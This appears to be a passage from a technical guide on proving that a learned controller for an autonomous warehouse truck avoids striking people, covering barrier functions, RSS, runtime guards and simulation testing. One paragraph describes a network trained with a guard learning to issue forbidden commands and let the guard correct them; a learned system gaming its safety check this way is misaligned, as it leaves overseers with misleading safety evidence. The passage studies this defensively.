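a ≤ (γh − v)/(0.5 + v/b)

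At 2 m/s and 2.6 m on a dry floor, h is 0.27 m. With γ = 10 per second, the acceleration limit is +0.36 m/s², close to the original rule's +0.35 m/s². With γ = 1 per second, the truck must brake at 0.95 m/s². The value of γ therefore determines how early the truck slows down, and the SRS has to record it.

This condition assumes continuous checking, but the truck holds each command for a tenth of a second. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a version for fixed cycles, in which h at the next step must be at least (1 − η) times its current value, with η between 0 and 1. The truck's rule is the most permissive case, η = 1. With η = 0, the spare distance must never shrink, so the truck in the example would have to brake at 1.08 m/s².

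Finding a suitable h is the hard part. If h were the gap alone, d − 0.5, its rate of change would be −v, which does not include the commanded acceleration, so the condition could not rule out any acceleration. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, had this problem when steering a wheeled robot. They measured the distance to the obstacle from a point slightly ahead of the robot's centre, so that turning affected the distance at once, and increased the required clearance to match.

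Ames and colleagues describe a more general approach, in which engineers choose a back-up manoeuvre and set h to the lowest value that some measure of safety reaches during the manoeuvre. The truck's h follows this pattern, with the gap as the measure and the independent stop as the manoeuvre.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the system. Ames and colleagues assume known equations of motion in which the command enters linearly. The truck's equations fit that form, but they also assume that the motor delivers each commanded acceleration instantly. Guerrier and colleagues write that constructing a barrier function requires complete knowledge of the system's dynamics, and that engineers generally prefer basic models in practice. Their simulations treated a four-wheeled robot as a single point with a heading.

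A barrier function tolerates some error. Outside the safe set, h is negative and the condition requires it to rise. Ames and colleagues point out that this returns the system to the safe set after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. On the wet floor, h is −0.9 m. Braking at 0.8 m/s² raises h by 0.4 m every second, and h turns positive shortly before the truck stops.

### Reachable sets

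Reachability analysis handles model error by bounding it explicitly. The forward reachable set contains every state the truck could be in after a given number of steps, for all disturbances within the bounds. The backward reachable set contains every state from which some sequence of commands brings the truck to a chosen target despite those disturbances. Engineers could forbid any command whose forward set contains a state in which the truck touches a person, or extends outside the backward set for the target "standing still, short of the person".

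Hadjiloizou and colleagues use a similar pair of conditions for a small drone in a narrowing artificial canyon, where its downdraught rebounds from the walls. Their second condition is that the drone must be able to return to its current state after carrying out a command. Every forward command would fail this condition for a truck that cannot reverse, so the state that must remain reachable has to suit the machine.

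Wider bounds on the disturbance enlarge the forward set and shrink the backward one, so fewer commands pass. The drone therefore estimates its bounds from recent flight data and sets them three standard deviations either side of the predicted mean. The researchers state that this covers well-behaved disturbances such as gusts but not a person suddenly pushing the drone. The method also relies on a linear approximation of the motion, which keeps the calculation fast enough to run in flight. Bounds that change during operation are awkward for an SRS, because the same command in the same position can be forbidden one day and permitted the next. Testers would have to record the current bounds as part of x.

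### True state and measured state

As in the hazard analysis, x has to be the true state, so that a person the scanner misses still counts. The gap d is therefore the real distance. A simulator can record this distance, and testers should use it to count violations, but a guard on the real truck has only measurements. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes a formally verified safety function for a mobile robot, acknowledges that its proof does not establish whether the sensor data are valid.

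Engineers can therefore derive a stricter version for the measured state, which forbids a command if the original version forbids it in any true state consistent with the readings. For the truck, this means assuming the shortest gap, highest speed and most slippery floor possible.

Suppose the scanner is accurate to 5 cm and the speed sensor to 0.05 m/s, and the readings are up to 0.1 s old. To hold 2 m/s on a dry floor, the truck needs 2.53 m of true gap. The measured gap has to be larger:

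- The speed error adds 0.10 m, because a truck at 2.05 m/s takes longer to stop.
- The distance error adds 0.05 m.
- The delay adds 0.21 m, the distance the truck travels before the reading arrives.

The total is 2.89 m. More than half of the margin comes from the delay, so faster processing would save more space than a better scanner.

Whether an overestimate or an underestimate is dangerous depends on the quantity. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that estimates the grip of the car in front. Underestimating that grip is dangerous because the front car can stop sooner than expected. For the truck's own grip, an overestimate is dangerous. Mistaking a wet floor for a dry one makes the required gap 1.17 m too short.

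Sensor errors have no absolute maximum, so the SIL has to determine the size of the margin. SIL 2 allows the truck to fail in at most one encounter in ten million, so errors may exceed the margin no more often than that, even if nothing else fails. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the margin would have to be 5.2 standard deviations. A margin of three standard deviations would be too small in about one encounter in 740. Real errors include missed people and the effects of dirty lenses, which a normal distribution doesn't describe. Koopman and colleagues add that averaging many readings may not help, because a vehicle has to react before it can collect enough of them.

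### The cost of forbidding too much

Assuming the worst case everywhere is the easiest way to deal with uncertainty, but it slows the truck. If the speed limit were always set for a wet floor, the truck could drive at only 1.6 m/s with a person 2.6 m ahead, even though 2 m/s is safe on a dry floor. Each additional margin lowers the speed further, and operators who find their trucks too slow have a reason to switch the protection off.

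The effect can be large for road vehicles. Koopman and colleagues calculate the gap needed between two cars at 25 m/s when the front car can brake at up to 1 g. The rear car needs 40.5 m if it can brake at 0.6 g or more, but 695 m if ice may reduce its braking to 0.05 g. Other drivers would not tolerate a 695 m gap on a summer day.

One proposal divides the ODD into many small regions, called micro-ODDs, each with its own bounds and safe distance. The truck could have one region for dry floors and another for wet ones. Each region also gives testers a concrete worst case to test physically. The division is worthwhile only if the vehicle can detect which region it is in and the tighter bounds allow noticeably freer movement.

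### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a widely used rule set of this kind for road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS formalises five rules of careful driving: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

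For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + a_accel ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_accel ρ)²/(2 a_min) − v_f²/(2 a_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_accel during its response time ρ and then brakes at a_min or harder, while the front car brakes at a_max at most. When the gap falls below d_min, the situation is dangerous and the rear car owes a "proper response". It may accelerate by no more than a_accel until ρ has passed, and must then brake at a_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay where it is.

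A proof by induction shows that a car obeying this never hits the one in front. A safe situation either stays safe or becomes dangerous. If it becomes dangerous, the proper response leads without a collision to a safe gap or a standstill, and the argument starts again. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, treats each rule as a condition paired with a response. The truck's SRS entry already has this form, with a condition and a required command.

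*Hermes Seal* (2026) applies the formula to a car approaching a stop sign, where v_f is zero and the last term drops out. The truck's case is almost identical. With a response time of 0.6 s (one control cycle plus the delay of the independent stop) and no acceleration, the RSS formula gives 2.53 m, the same distance as the truck's rule for holding speed.

The truck's rule assumes that the vehicle does not accelerate during the response time, whereas RSS lets it accelerate throughout. If the network could keep commanding +1 m/s² for the full 0.6 s, the truck would need 3.63 m. The truck's formula is valid only if triggering the independent stop cuts the drive power at once, so the SRS has to require that.

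### Criticisms of RSS and the replies

The proof depends on parameters that a driver cannot know. If the front car brakes harder than a_max, the cars may crash even though the rear car followed every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this because setting a_max very high would make the model safer but would force the car to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which normal traffic does not allow. They say regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow.

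Koopman and colleagues object that conditions can change during a stop. Brakes overheat, a puddle or patch of ice lies under only one car's wheels, and slopes and bends reduce grip. They also found that the formula misses some crashes because it compares only where the cars come to rest. A rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car during braking even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. At 25 m/s, with the rear car braking at 1 g and the front car at 0.3 g, the original formula gives a required gap of zero and their extended version gives 1.4 m. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. A test script that checked only final positions would miss the same crashes.

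The researchers handle changing conditions by dividing them into regions called micro-ODDs. The proof holds within each region, but it is uncertain whether the vehicle has chosen the right one. They concede that this can look like merely moving the uncertainty, and they leave the mathematics of choosing a region to future work. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the research and employed one of the three researchers. For the truck, choosing between "dry" and "wet" would itself become part of the safety function, because a wrong choice removes more than a metre of necessary gap.

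*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports the objection that RSS's assumptions about other road users may be too simple for mixed traffic. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can assign blame to a vehicle even when its departure from the proper response helped someone else. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes that delays can cause two cars to identify different start times for the same dangerous situation.

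RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, a weaker goal than never being in one. The truck's SRS forbids striking a person whoever is at fault, yet its formula assumes the person stands still. From 2 m/s on a dry floor, the truck takes 1.93 s to stop, including the control cycle and the delay. Someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 2.7 m in that time, so the required gap rises from 2.53 m to 5.24 m. With 2.6 m between them, the truck could travel at only about 0.95 m/s. The assumed walking speed therefore affects the truck's behaviour more than any of the sensor margins, and it belongs in the SRS alongside b and the delay.

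## Blocking forbidden commands at run time

Once engineers have a rule for forbidden commands, they can leave it out of the truck and rely on training, build it into how the network chooses commands, or put it in a guard between the network and the motor. Their choice determines what they must prove in simulation.

| Design | A forbidden command | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | Reaches the motor | The network gives one less than once in a million hours |
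| Restricted choice | Is not available to the network | The permitted set is correct in every state |
| Guard after the network | Meets a separate check | The network gives one rarely, and the guard stops nearly all of them |

### Penalties in training

Designers who rely on training usually subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, as in the simulated delivery vehicle that lost 10 points for a collision. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this a soft constraint, because the controller can still give any command. The reward may omit a detail that matters for safety, and even a correct reward does not guarantee safe behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

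With a penalty, a network can also raise its average score by risking violations. Suppose the truck's network earns one point for each second it saves and loses 100 points for a violation. If driving faster past the end of a rack saves one second, doing so raises the average score whenever the chance of a violation is below 1 in 100. For a chance of one in ten million to lower the average score, the penalty would have to exceed ten million points. A network that trained on a million such encounters would probably never incur that penalty, and so would learn nothing from it.

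### Replacement, projection and masking

Stricter methods apply the truck's rule before any command reaches the motor. For example, suppose the truck is moving at 2 m/s on a dry floor with a person 2.6 m ahead. The rule permits commands from −2 to about +0.35 m/s², but the network outputs +1 m/s².

With *replacement*, the computer executes the proposed command only if it is permitted. Otherwise it executes either a random permitted command or the output of a fixed fail-safe controller. Random commands help a network explore during training, but a truck in service needs the fail-safe controller, which here brakes at 1.5 m/s².

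*Projection* replaces the proposed command a with the closest permitted command, â, and executes that. For the truck, â is +0.35 m/s², so it keeps accelerating towards the person but can still stop in time. With several outputs, the computer has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, often with constraints from a control barrier function. Some commands, such as "sound the horn" and "lower the forks", have no obvious distance between them.

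*Masking* removes the forbidden commands before the network chooses. Suppose +1 is forbidden, and during training the network selects +1 with probability 0.5, 0 with 0.3 and −1 with 0.2. The mask sets the probability of +1 to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.5, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. The computer therefore needs the whole permitted set, whereas replacement needs only one check and one safe alternative.

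Masking is harder when commands vary continuously. Krasowski and colleagues propose a simple version that scales the network's full range into a smaller permitted interval with the same midpoint. The truck's range is centred on −0.5 m/s², so the widest such interval in the example runs from −1.35 to +0.35 m/s². Scaling turns a command to hold speed into braking at 0.22 m/s² and makes full braking unavailable. If the truck has to brake harder than 0.5 m/s², no suitable interval exists. The researchers acknowledge that the method can be overcautious and suggest more flexible shapes for the permitted set.

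They compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the systems safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training further, so penalties are useful alongside a check, although they cannot replace it. As with the truck's rule, the guarantee holds only if the system starts in a recoverable state and the model covers everything relevant that the real equipment can do.

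### The architecture in TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469, as reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes similar arrangements in functional safety terms. A supervision function can confine the AI to a safe subset of commands, or a monitor can switch to a back-up built without AI, which may be an alternative controller or a power cut. The clause also covers several learned models that vote on the output. Under the clause, one of these arrangements alone may be enough.

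For the truck, the guard would combine supervision with the independent stop as its back-up. Ten times a second, it would work as follows:

1. The guard reads the network's command and measures the speed and distance itself.
2. It calculates the gap that the command needs, with the margins for measurement error. Holding 2 m/s on a dry floor needs a measured gap of 2.89 m.
3. If the measured gap is at least that long, the command passes unchanged.
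4. If it is shorter, the guard triggers the independent stop.
5. The guard also triggers the stop if no command arrives or if its own self-test fails.

In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) adapt the TR 5469 architecture to shutdown functions in the process industry. They limit the back-up to reaching a safe state and "not much more", which keeps it simple enough to verify by ordinary methods.

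*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) sets out three claims that the monitor and back-up must support if the equipment has no other safety function: the monitor hands over control before the system becomes unsafe, the back-up can then keep the system safe, and neither the AI nor the monitor can make the back-up fail. The truck would not satisfy the last claim if the network could keep driving the motor against the brakes, so this claim too depends on the stop cutting the drive power.

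### Two experiments with shields

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a guard of this kind a shield. Jin and colleagues tested several on a simulated robot that crosses a small grid to reach a goal. They trained the robot on one map and tested it on another with new obstacles blocking its usual route. Without a shield, it followed the old route and hit an obstacle. A simple shield that replaced each unsafe move with "stop" prevented the collision, but the robot stood in front of the obstacle indefinitely.

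Their own shield simulates a few moves ahead and picks a safe move that still leads towards the goal. When the shield looked one step beyond the next move, the robot's routes to the goal were on average 6 per cent longer than the shortest. Each move took 1.15 s of computing time, compared with 0.72 s for a robot retrained on the new map. Predicting one more step shortened the routes slightly but raised the time to 1.76 s, far more than the tenth of a second available to the truck.

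On another map, a gate stayed shut until the third time step. The unshielded robot hit it, while the robot with the simple shield waited and then took the shortest route, outperforming the robot with the predictive shield. Depending on the layout, a stop-only shield can therefore work without hurting performance or prevent the robot from completing its task. The shielded robots' lack of collisions follows from a proof that assumes a correct model, so it is little evidence of how often a shield would fail in a real building.

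Hadjiloizou and colleagues flew a real drone through their narrowing canyon while its network was still learning. A guard checked each command and replaced unsafe ones with those of a conventional controller. The team made five flights with worst-case assumptions about air disturbance and five with bounds that the drone updated in flight. In the canyon, the guard accepted an average of 25 per cent of the network's commands with the worst-case assumptions and 63 per cent with the updated bounds.

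These figures measure how much the guards interfered. The published results do not count collisions or near misses, so they cannot show that the extra freedom was equally safe. The conventional controller was designed for still air and had not been proven safe in the canyon. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. The network was trained to copy the conventional controller, so the flights do not show what a learned controller adds.

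### Dividing the target between network and guard

A guard reduces what the simulations have to prove. If the guard fails independently of the network, the rate at which forbidden commands reach the motor is the violation rate multiplied by the guard's probability of failure on demand:

10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour

The truck stays within SIL 2 if the network causes fewer than one violation in 10,000 hours and the guard misses fewer than one violation in 100. The simulations then have to demonstrate a violation rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour instead of 10⁻⁶, which takes roughly a hundredth of the test time. At ten encounters an hour, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour equals one violation in 100,000 encounters.

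Testers have to count episodes rather than commands for this calculation. A network that brakes 0.8 s late gives several forbidden commands in a row, but they count as one demand on the guard because a broken guard will miss all of them.

The SIL requirement now applies to the guard. A violation rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour places 0.88 demands a year on the guard in continuous operation, which is just within low-demand mode. In that mode, SIL 2 requires a failure probability below 0.01. The network's permitted violation rate is ten times the highest rate for SIL 1, so the network has no SIL of its own. The guard's developers can use the established process, with hardware failure rates, proof tests and reviewed code. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes safety monitors as a way to provide protection in a simpler system when the learned component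 is hard to assure.

Under this allowance, a fleet of 100 trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year could produce 50 violations a year, and the guards could fail to block one every two years.

### When the network and the guard share a scanner

The multiplication is valid only if the guard is no more likely to fail during a violation than at other times. If the network and the guard use the same laser scanner, dirt on the lens can hide a person from both, and then the network does not brake and the guard does not intervene.

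Let β be the share of violations that come from such scanner errors, and assume that the guard misses all of these and 1 per cent of the rest. The rate at which forbidden commands reach the motor becomes

10⁻⁴ × [β + (1 − β) × 0.01] per hour

If β is 1 per cent, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the SIL 2 limit. If β is 10 per cent, it is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high even for SIL 1. Improving the guard's electronics would hardly help at 10 per cent, because a guard that never failed in any other way would still let through 10⁻⁵ forbidden commands per hour.

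*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls for an analysis of how separate the guard is from the sensor, and gives a similar input data stream as an example of a common cause of failure. A second scanner of the same model would help if the first had a dirty lens, but both would miss a person whose dark clothing reflects too little light. A radar or a pressure-sensitive bumper works on a different principle, though a bumper detects a person only on contact and would suit only low speeds.

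Even with separate distance sensors, the network and the guard may both rely on the same wheel sensor, which reads zero if the wheels lock and slide. They may also share a power supply, or a configuration file that gives the wrong load. Engineers can look for such shared dependencies by running both in simulation and counting the violations that the guard misses. TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks do not fail together. For the scanner, simulation works only if the simulated scanner misses people in the same circumstances as the real one. If the simulator supplies perfect distances, β will appear to be zero.

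### Other ways a guard can fail

A guard can work as designed and still allow a collision if its model of the equipment is wrong. If the model is based on a dry floor, the guard lets the truck hold 2 m/s until the person is 2.53 m away. On a wet floor where the brakes slow the truck at only 0.8 m/s², the truck hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. A simulator based on the same dry floor would show the truck stopping in time.

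Worst-case assumptions prevent this but reduce speed. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise. Its basic example is a guard for a train, with a rule much like the truck's. In an extended version, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ. Both θ and φ are unknown at first, so the guard assumes the weakest braking that their bounds allow. It narrows those bounds as it measures how the train responds.

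Suppose the truck's guard starts with the bounds θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.2 m/s². A command to brake at 1.5 m/s² guarantees a deceleration of only 1.0 m/s², and the braking distance from 2 m/s is 2 m. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration rises to 1.375 m/s² and the distance falls to 1.45 m. This version assumes that θ and φ stay the same for the whole journey. Another version, for unknown slopes, lets conditions change with position, but only gradually. Neither version covers a puddle with a sharp edge, where measurements on the dry side would make the guard too permissive.

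If someone steps out so close that no command is permitted, replacement with a fixed braking command still works, but projection has no solution and masking divides by zero. A program that does not handle these cases may crash or send nothing. One form of projection plans several steps ahead and can fall back on the plan from the previous cycle. The truck's SRS already specifies which command to send when none is permitted.

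A guard is more likely to intervene too late if it waits for the last safe moment. Winther and Fredriksen point out that monitoring the state of the system, rather than the AI's output, gives the AI the most freedom. Whether the back-up can take over in time then depends on how fast the state changes. The truck's rule must use the guard's own cycle time. If the guard checks every 0.3 s instead of every 0.1 s, the truck covers another 0.4 m before the guard can act. According to Jin and colleagues, acting at the last moment can also make a machine oscillate at the edge of the permitted region.

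A network can also learn to rely on the guard. Suppose designers train the truck's network with projection switched on and reward it only for quick deliveries. The guard then changes a command of +1 near a person to the fastest permitted command, so the network can output +1 all the time and let the guard correct it. The motor never receives a forbidden command in training, yet the network commits violations in most encounters. At ten violations an hour, a guard that misses 1 per cent would let one through every ten hours on average.

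Penalizing each intervention, as Krasowski and colleagues did in their experiments, discourages this. Testers need to count violations at the network's output, before the guard acts. If they count them at the motor, they will credit the guard's work to the network, then count that work a second time when they multiply by the guard's failure probability.

### Whether the safety function still needs a learned controller

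Winther and Fredriksen argue that designers should first try to keep AI out of the safety function. People usually want AI in a machine for smoother or more efficient operation rather than for safety, and a conventional safety layer can protect people while the AI provides it. In their example, a car uses AI for adaptive cruise control, while radar or lidar with simple rules prevents collisions. An AI error then triggers an unnecessary intervention, which is a reliability problem rather than a safety problem and needs less rigorous evidence. Myklebust and colleagues likewise expect AI to be part of a process-industry safety function only "in rare cases".

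Run-time blocking suits the truck's main hazard because stopping short of an object ahead takes only a distance sensor and one formula. The network can then be used just to save time and energy, which puts it at usage level C in TR 5469.

However, if the safety calculation assumes a violation rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, it depends on the network. If a new warehouse layout raised the rate to one per hour, a guard that misses 1 per cent of violations would no longer be enough. The supplier can avoid this dependence by building the guard to meet 10⁻⁶ per hour however badly the network drives. At ten encounters an hour, that guard may fail in no more than one encounter in ten million. Simulation of the network would then mainly show that the truck does not stop too often.

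The case for learned components is stronger where conventional rules cannot recognise the hazard. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. They also note that a monitor discards any command it cannot accept, even one better than the conventional controller's. The truck, for example, has to slow down for every pedestrian who might walk straight towards it. A learned model that predicted where pedestrians were going could let the truck go faster, but safety would then depend on those predictions.

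For other hazards, stopping is not a safe response. A drone in a canyon cannot safely cut its motors, and an insulin pump can harm a patient by giving too much or too little insulin. The back-up then has to fly the drone or choose a dose, which may be nearly as hard as the original task.

A rule could easily forbid the truck to move while the worker is reaching between a pallet and a rack, but the forward scanner cannot see the worker's arm. Detecting it might take a camera and a second neural network, which would put a learned component inside the guard. Bloomfield and colleagues advise against this because a guard needs more assurance than the learned component it checks. But TR 5469 allows AI in a monitor if developers justify its independence from the main system. A simpler solution is to change the task so that the truck cannot start until the worker has stepped back and pressed a release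 button.

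## Designing simulation tests across the operational design domain

Whether or not the truck has a guard, its designers need to know in which conditions the network gives forbidden commands. In simulation they can try thousands of conditions without endangering anyone. The work has five steps:

1. Turn the ODD into parameters, each with a range of values.
2. Add faults and disturbances.
3. Choose which combinations of values to run.
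4. Run the controller in a closed loop, so that each command moves the simulated truck and changes the next inputs.
5. Check every command against F(x).

The simulation has to be closed-loop because errors build up. If testers only replayed recordings from a real truck, a network that braked too gently would still receive the distances produced by the original, harder braking, so its mistake would not affect its later inputs.

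### Parameters and faults

Six parameters describe an encounter between the truck and one person:

| Parameter | Five levels |
|---|---|
| Truck speed when the person appears | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 m/s |
| Load | 0, 250, 500, 750, 1,000 kg |
| Hardest braking the floor allows | 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 m/s² |
| Distance at which the person appears | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 m |
| Walking speed towards the truck | 0, 0.35, 0.7, 1.05, 1.4 m/s |
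| Share of the scanner's light that clothing reflects | 2, 5, 10, 40, 80 per cent |

Warehouse lighting is also part of the ODD. It should hardly matter to a laser scanner, but testers can still vary it as a control. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) does this with a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. The time of day in the simulator changes only the lighting, so any effect on the manoeuvre would point to a fault in the test set-up.

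Simulation tests can add faults to the ordinary conditions. TR 5469 notes that simulation lets testers inject faults into the whole system or single components, and in combinations that physical tests cannot reach. For the truck, they could delay the scan by 0.2 s, block a tenth of the beams, make the wheel sensor read 5 per cent low, drop a command, or put a puddle in the braking path. Running every test once without faults and once with each of these five faults multiplies the number of tests by six.

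### The automatic checker

After every command, the checker reads the true gap, speed and floor grip from the simulator and calculates F(x). It then applies the 0.3 s response limit and records whether the command is a violation. If every command is forbidden, it requires the hardest braking the floor allows. It also saves the run's settings and random seed so that engineers can replay the run exactly.

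Counting only collisions would miss most of the network's errors. Suppose the truck approaches a stationary person at 2 m/s on a dry floor, and the network holds its speed until the gap is 1.2 m. Full braking then stops the truck 20 cm short, so no collision is counted, although the truck would have hit the person if its brakes had been slightly weaker. Holding 2 m/s is forbidden at gaps below 2.53 m, so the network gave forbidden commands for about 0.67 s, more than twice the response time.

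The checker should also be independent of the score used in training. In the J-turn study, the training score covered only the final heading, collisions and jerkiness. The researchers added a requirement that the car be settled when normal driving resumes. Twenty simulated cars completed the turn but failed this requirement because they were still rotating or sliding.

Testers should run the checker twice on each command, once with the true state and once with the measured state and its safety margins. Comparing the two results helps to locate the cause of a failure.

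| True state | Measured state | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbidden | The readings were good enough, and the network chose badly; a guard using them would intervene |
| Forbidden | Permitted | The sensor error exceeded the margin; a guard using the same readings would miss the violation |
| Permitted | Forbidden | The truck still had room, but a guard would stop it |

The second row gives an estimate of β, the share of violations that a shared scanner hides from the guard. If 3 of 200 violation episodes fall in this row, the estimate is 1.5 per cent. This estimate is valid for real use only if the simulated scenarios occur as often as they do there and the simulated scanner errs in the same way as the real one.

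### Model-, software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests

Testers can connect the simulated warehouse to three versions of the controller.

| Type | What runs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | The trained network in its development software | Bad decisions that the network learned in training |
| Software in the loop | The compiled program for the truck, on an ordinary computer | Conversion faults, such as rounded weights or a wrong unit |
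| Hardware in the loop | The truck's own computer, wired to simulated sensors and a simulated motor | Late commands, lost messages and an overloaded processor |

For example, with the person 2.6 m ahead on a dry floor, the acceleration limit at 2 m/s is about +0.35 m/s². If the trained network commands +0.34 m/s² and the compiled version, with rounded weights, commands +0.37 m/s², only the test of the compiled version shows the violation.

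Hardware tests run in real time. If each encounter lasts 20 s, all 15,625 combinations of the six parameters take 87 hours on one rig, while 125 of them take 42 minutes. Testers can therefore run a wide range of scenarios with the model and repeat a selection on the hardware, including every scenario that produced a violation or came close to one. TR 5469 recommends using the same scenarios at all three levels because this reduces the number of physical tests. Using the same scenarios also helps with diagnosis, because if the compiled program passes a scenario that the truck's computer fails, the likely cause is timing or wiring.

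Real components can also supply the inputs. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this helps make the test data representative of what the system will meet. For instance, a real scanner aimed at a moving dummy produces reflections that a programmer might not think to simulate. The brakes and tyres are still simulated in all three types of test.

### Grids, combinations and random samples

| Choice of tests | Number for the truck | Violations it can miss |
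|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 15,625 | Those that occur only between the chosen levels |
| Every pair of values | 25 | Most of those that need three particular values together |
| Every triple of values | At least 125 | Most of those that need four particular values together |
| Random draws from the operating profile | Depends on the budget | Those in rare conditions |
| Search for violations | Depends on the budget | Those in regions that the search does not reach |

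A full grid runs every combination, which for six parameters at five levels means 5⁶ = 15,625 tests. *Tests and Audit Requirements* (Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues), a report from a French project on automated road transport, warns that critical cases can fall between the values of a coarse grid, while a fine grid needs too much computing. If the truck's network errs only when a person appears between 2.4 and 2.6 m ahead, the five-level grid will miss the error. Adding one level between each pair of neighbours gives nine levels and 531,441 tests, including some at 2.5 m, which is inside that range.

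Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran a full grid of 1,152 simulated J-turns, varying the weather, the wait before the manoeuvre and two thresholds at which the controller switches from one phase to the next. An earlier evaluation, on dry asphalt from a single starting state, had reported 90.11 per cent success. On the grid, 215 trials (18.7 per cent) completed the turn within the same tolerance of 10 degrees, and 195 (16.9 per cent) also ended with the car settled. In 299 trials the car turned less than 30 degrees.

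The drop is large, but 83 per cent is not the controller's failure rate on real roads. A grid gives rain the same weight as clear weather, however rarely it rains. The grid also varied the switching thresholds, which are part of the controller, so many trials tested settings nobody had tuned it for. Since the time of day and the length of the recording afterwards should make no difference, the 1,152 trials cover only 192 physically different conditions, each run six times.

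Combinatorial testing needs far fewer runs because it covers every combination of values for only a few parameters at a time. Any two of the truck's parameters have 25 combinations of values, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and 25 are enough for six parameters. Each parameter's values are numbered 0 to 4, and each ordered pair of numbers (i, j) defines one test. The test's six settings are the remainders of i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j and i + 4j after division by 5. Any two settings determine i and j, so each combination of values for any two parameters appears in exactly one test.

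Suppose a violation occurs only with the most slippery floor, a full load and the darkest clothing. These three parameters have 125 possible combinations of values, and the 25 tests cover 25 of them, so the chance that they include this one is one in five. A set that covers every three-parameter combination is certain to include it, but needs at least 125 tests. If the violation also requires a top-speed approach, a set of 125 tests again has only a one-in-five chance of including it.

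Random sampling draws each scenario with the probability it has in the operating profile. Suppose 2 per cent of encounters happen on the most slippery floor, 10 per cent with a full load and 1 per cent with the darkest clothing, all independently. The three coincide on average once in 50,000 encounters, so 15,625 random tests have a 27 per cent chance of including that combination. However, the share of random tests with a violation directly estimates the rate in service, which neither a grid nor a combinatorial set provides.

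*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) finds that concentrating tests on the hardest cases, such as top speed, a short gap and a slippery floor, may not expose the failures. A network trained mostly on difficult encounters may well do worse in an easy one. The paper recommends spreading tests evenly as a fallback when nobody knows where the failures lie.

### What a coverage figure measures

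A coverage percentage depends heavily on how coverage is defined. In one index, Chandra Shekar and colleagues count the share of each parameter's levels that appear in at least one test. For the truck, five tests would score 100 per cent: one with every parameter at its first level, one with every parameter at its second, and so on. The researchers therefore also measure how much of the border between passing and failing conditions the tests have reached.

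Dispersion is a stricter measure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the radius of the largest empty space between tests. If each of the truck's parameters runs from 0 to 1, the full grid still leaves some points 0.31 away from the nearest test.

Some testers count the neurons that a set of tests activates, by analogy with code coverage. Régnier and colleagues consider this of limited use because correct and faulty runs can activate largely the same neurons.

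### Falsification

Falsification is a directed search for a scenario in which the controller breaks a stated rule. The search needs a score that measures how close each run came to a violation. For the truck, the margin at each moment is the highest permitted acceleration minus the acceleration the network commands, and the score can be the smallest margin in the run. A negative score means the run contained a violation. At 2 m/s on a dry floor, holding speed leaves a margin of 0.35 m/s² when the person is 2.6 m ahead and 0.15 m/s² when the person is 2.56 m ahead.

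A basic version, simulated annealing, works as follows:

1. Run a random scenario and record its score.
2. Change the scenario slightly, for example by making the person appear 10 cm closer, and run it again.
3. If the score falls, continue from the new scenario. If it rises by Δ, continue from the new scenario only with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a setting of the search (unrelated to the scanner's β).
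4. Stop when the score falls below zero or the budget runs out.

The search can leave a local minimum if it sometimes accepts a safer scenario. A local minimum is a scenario that every small change makes safer, even though a violation exists elsewhere. Corso and colleagues add that when a score combines several rules, the quantity with the largest numbers can dominate it, so testers may need to rescale the quantities.

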